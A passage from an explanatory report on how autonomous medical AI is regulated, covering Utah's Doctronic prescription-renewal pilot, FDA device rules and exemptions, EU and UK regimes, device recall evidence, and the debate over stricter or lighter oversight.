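Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. Eleven of its members asked the state to halt the pilot, but the state refused. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the board of AI specialists overseeing the pilot included no doctors.

The main medical objection is that the software may lack information it needs. It has access to records of the medicines a pharmacy has supplied, but not necessarily to a patient's recent blood tests or a specialist's advice to stop taking a medicine. A patient whose kidneys have started to fail may feel well and answer every question correctly. Referring doubtful cases to a doctor doesn't help such a patient if nothing in the available record suggests a problem.

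The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that this information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot covers, but recommends encouraging patients to share their records, not requiring it. One reason it gives is that the list of medicines already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. However, the list included some drugs that the office thought needed monitoring. The same memorandum proposes that patients taking certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file, and that those taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

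The memorandum's comparison with existing practice is stronger. Utah pharmacists are already allowed to supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and a busy doctor might approve a routine renewal with little review. A rule requiring complete records would hold the software to a higher standard than some of the people it replaces. It would also exclude many of the patients the software might help most. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Still, an emergency refill is a temporary measure, whereas a patient could use the software for years without seeing a clinician.

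Liability is less clear than in eye screening. The office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May it proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. However, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary, an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* at the end of August still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but that is of limited use to a patient whose contract makes it hard to claim.

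After about three months, the office said on its undated status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Because there were so few patients and a doctor approved each renewal, the lack of such reports doesn't show that the software would be safe on its own.

Utah has since approved more pilots. Nolla Health's software can write a first prescription for mild or moderate acne, but only for eight creams, gels and similar products. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the company met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. These medicines are a better place to start than blood thinners because their most likely side effects are redness and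 peeling.

August AI's prescription-renewal pilot follows the same stages as Doctronic's, but doctors will continue to check at least 5% of prescriptions in each class after the last stage, according to Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?*. Such checks may be slow to expose a problem. If the software renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 1% are unsafe, doctors who check 50 at random have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the unsafe ones.

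### What the FDA regulates

US law treats software as a medical device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Since 2016 it has exempted clinical decision support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's history or a treatment guideline. It must support a health professional, not a patient. And the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

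A network that reads the X-ray of the man with the cough is therefore a device, even if a radiologist checks every result. Software that uses his notes and a published guideline to suggest an antibiotic to his doctor may be exempt if it shows its reasoning. If the same software advised the man directly, the exemption would not apply.

The FDA relaxed its interpretation of these conditions in its January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2022 version expected exempt software to offer a list of options, not a single answer. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add bad options to a list to avoid regulation. But the change also extends an exemption that relies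 on clinicians to notice bad advice, which they often fail to do.

Doctronic's software doesn't fit the exemption easily, because it deals with patients and is meant eventually to work without a professional. But the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). States regulate the practice of medicine and the FDA regulates devices, so software that prescribes arguably falls under both. If each regulator leaves oversight to the other, the software may not have to pass the kind of trial that IDx-DR did.

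### Clearance by similarity, and planned updates

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers often have to test accuracy, but they seldom have to run a trial of whether patients benefit.

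IDx-DR had no predicate, so it went through the De Novo route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The FDA then set requirements for later products of the same type, including clinical performance data. EyeArt, a competitor cleared in 2020, also had a pivotal trial. Similarity can therefore be a reasonable basis for clearance if the first device had good evidence and the FDA demands comparable evidence from its successors, but if the first device had little evidence, each new product can be cleared with just as little.

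Normally, a manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and its likely benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain a retinal network for a new camera and release it only if its sensitivity stays above 87% on 500 new patients with the disease. If the network passes, the company doesn't need to submit a new application. It would need to submit one to switch from screening adults to screening children, because that changes the intended use.

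These plans partly solve the problem of software changing faster than trials can test it. They work less well for a system built on another company's language model, because the manufacturer may not know what the supplier will change or when.

### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in at least Class IIa, the second-lowest of four classes, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the product gets its CE mark. IDx-DR is in Class IIa and ChestLink is in Class IIb. The regulation doesn't require a doctor to approve every result, so a manufacturer can get a CE mark for autonomous use if its evidence supports that use.

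The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Manufacturers will have to control the quality of training data, keep records of how the system operates and design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to override or stop the system, but the Act doesn't require them to check every case.

These duties don't apply yet. The Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to a separate list of uses that includes the triage of emergency patients. A company selling emergency triage software may therefore have to comply by the earlier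 date.

Hospitals still have some protection during the delay, because the device regulation applies in full. A revised EU directive also extends no-fault liability to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under rules from 2002. These put much of it in the lowest class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The agency plans to move many of these into higher classes. It also runs AI Airlock, a programme for testing how to regulate new products, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. Great Britain accepts many devices with a European CE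 mark.

UK radiation law requires employers to ensure that someone with suitable training and authorisation evaluates every medical X-ray and records the result. Software can't meet those requirements, so letting it report X-rays alone appears to be unlawful in British hospitals, even if the product has a CE mark. Autonomous software may be easier to introduce in eye screening, because photographs of the retina don't use X-rays. Researchers have tested EyeArt on 30,405 screening episodes in England, where its sensitivity was 95.7%.

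### The evidence behind cleared devices

Abulibdeh and colleagues could link very few authorised devices to a trial that measured patients' health, so clearance is weaker evidence of benefit to patients than many people assume. Many devices only mark up images or measure organs, and a survival trial would be excessive for software that measures the volume of a heart chamber. The shortage of trials matters more for tools that influence whether someone gets treatment.

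*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 6% recall rate mentioned earlier, counted 182 recalls, including more than one for some devices. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. The 6% rate isn't the share of devices that were dangerous, because a recall may only mean that the manufacturer sent out a software correction. The other 94% weren't necessarily safe either. A network that misses more disease in one group of patients doesn't visibly malfunction, so a hospital that never audits its results won't notice the problem or report it.

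### Stricter or lighter rules?

Supporters of stricter rules argue that software should have to prove itself before working independently, as doctors do. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania has proposed a form of licensing for AI that could at first limit a new system to supervised work. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor greatly changes a product after a health system has accepted it, and the changes get less scrutiny than the original. High standards don't necessarily prevent autonomy. In the eye-screening trial, IDx-DR had to meet preset targets in the clinics where staff would use it, and it became the first system to be authorised.

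The case for lighter rules is that delay also harms patients. The Utah memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the US are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group in Utah, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Small companies may also be unable to pay for large trials, which would leave the market to a few big ones.

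But people stop taking medicines for many reasons, including cost and side effects, and faster renewals would help with only some of them. The estimate of 125,000 deaths is therefore a poor guide to how many lives Doctronic could save. The argument that autonomous software improves access to care is much better supported in eye screening, where many patients go unexamined and a randomised trial found that such software got more of them screened.

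Regulators could reasonably ask for less evidence when a mistake is minor or someone is likely to catch it soon, as with an acne cream or a yearly eye examination. Renewing a blood thinner meets neither condition, because the first sign of a mistake may be a serious bleed. For such drugs, Utah could keep requiring a doctor's approval but let the software collect the history and prepare the request. This would save the doctor time while the state finds out how often the doctor and the software disagree.
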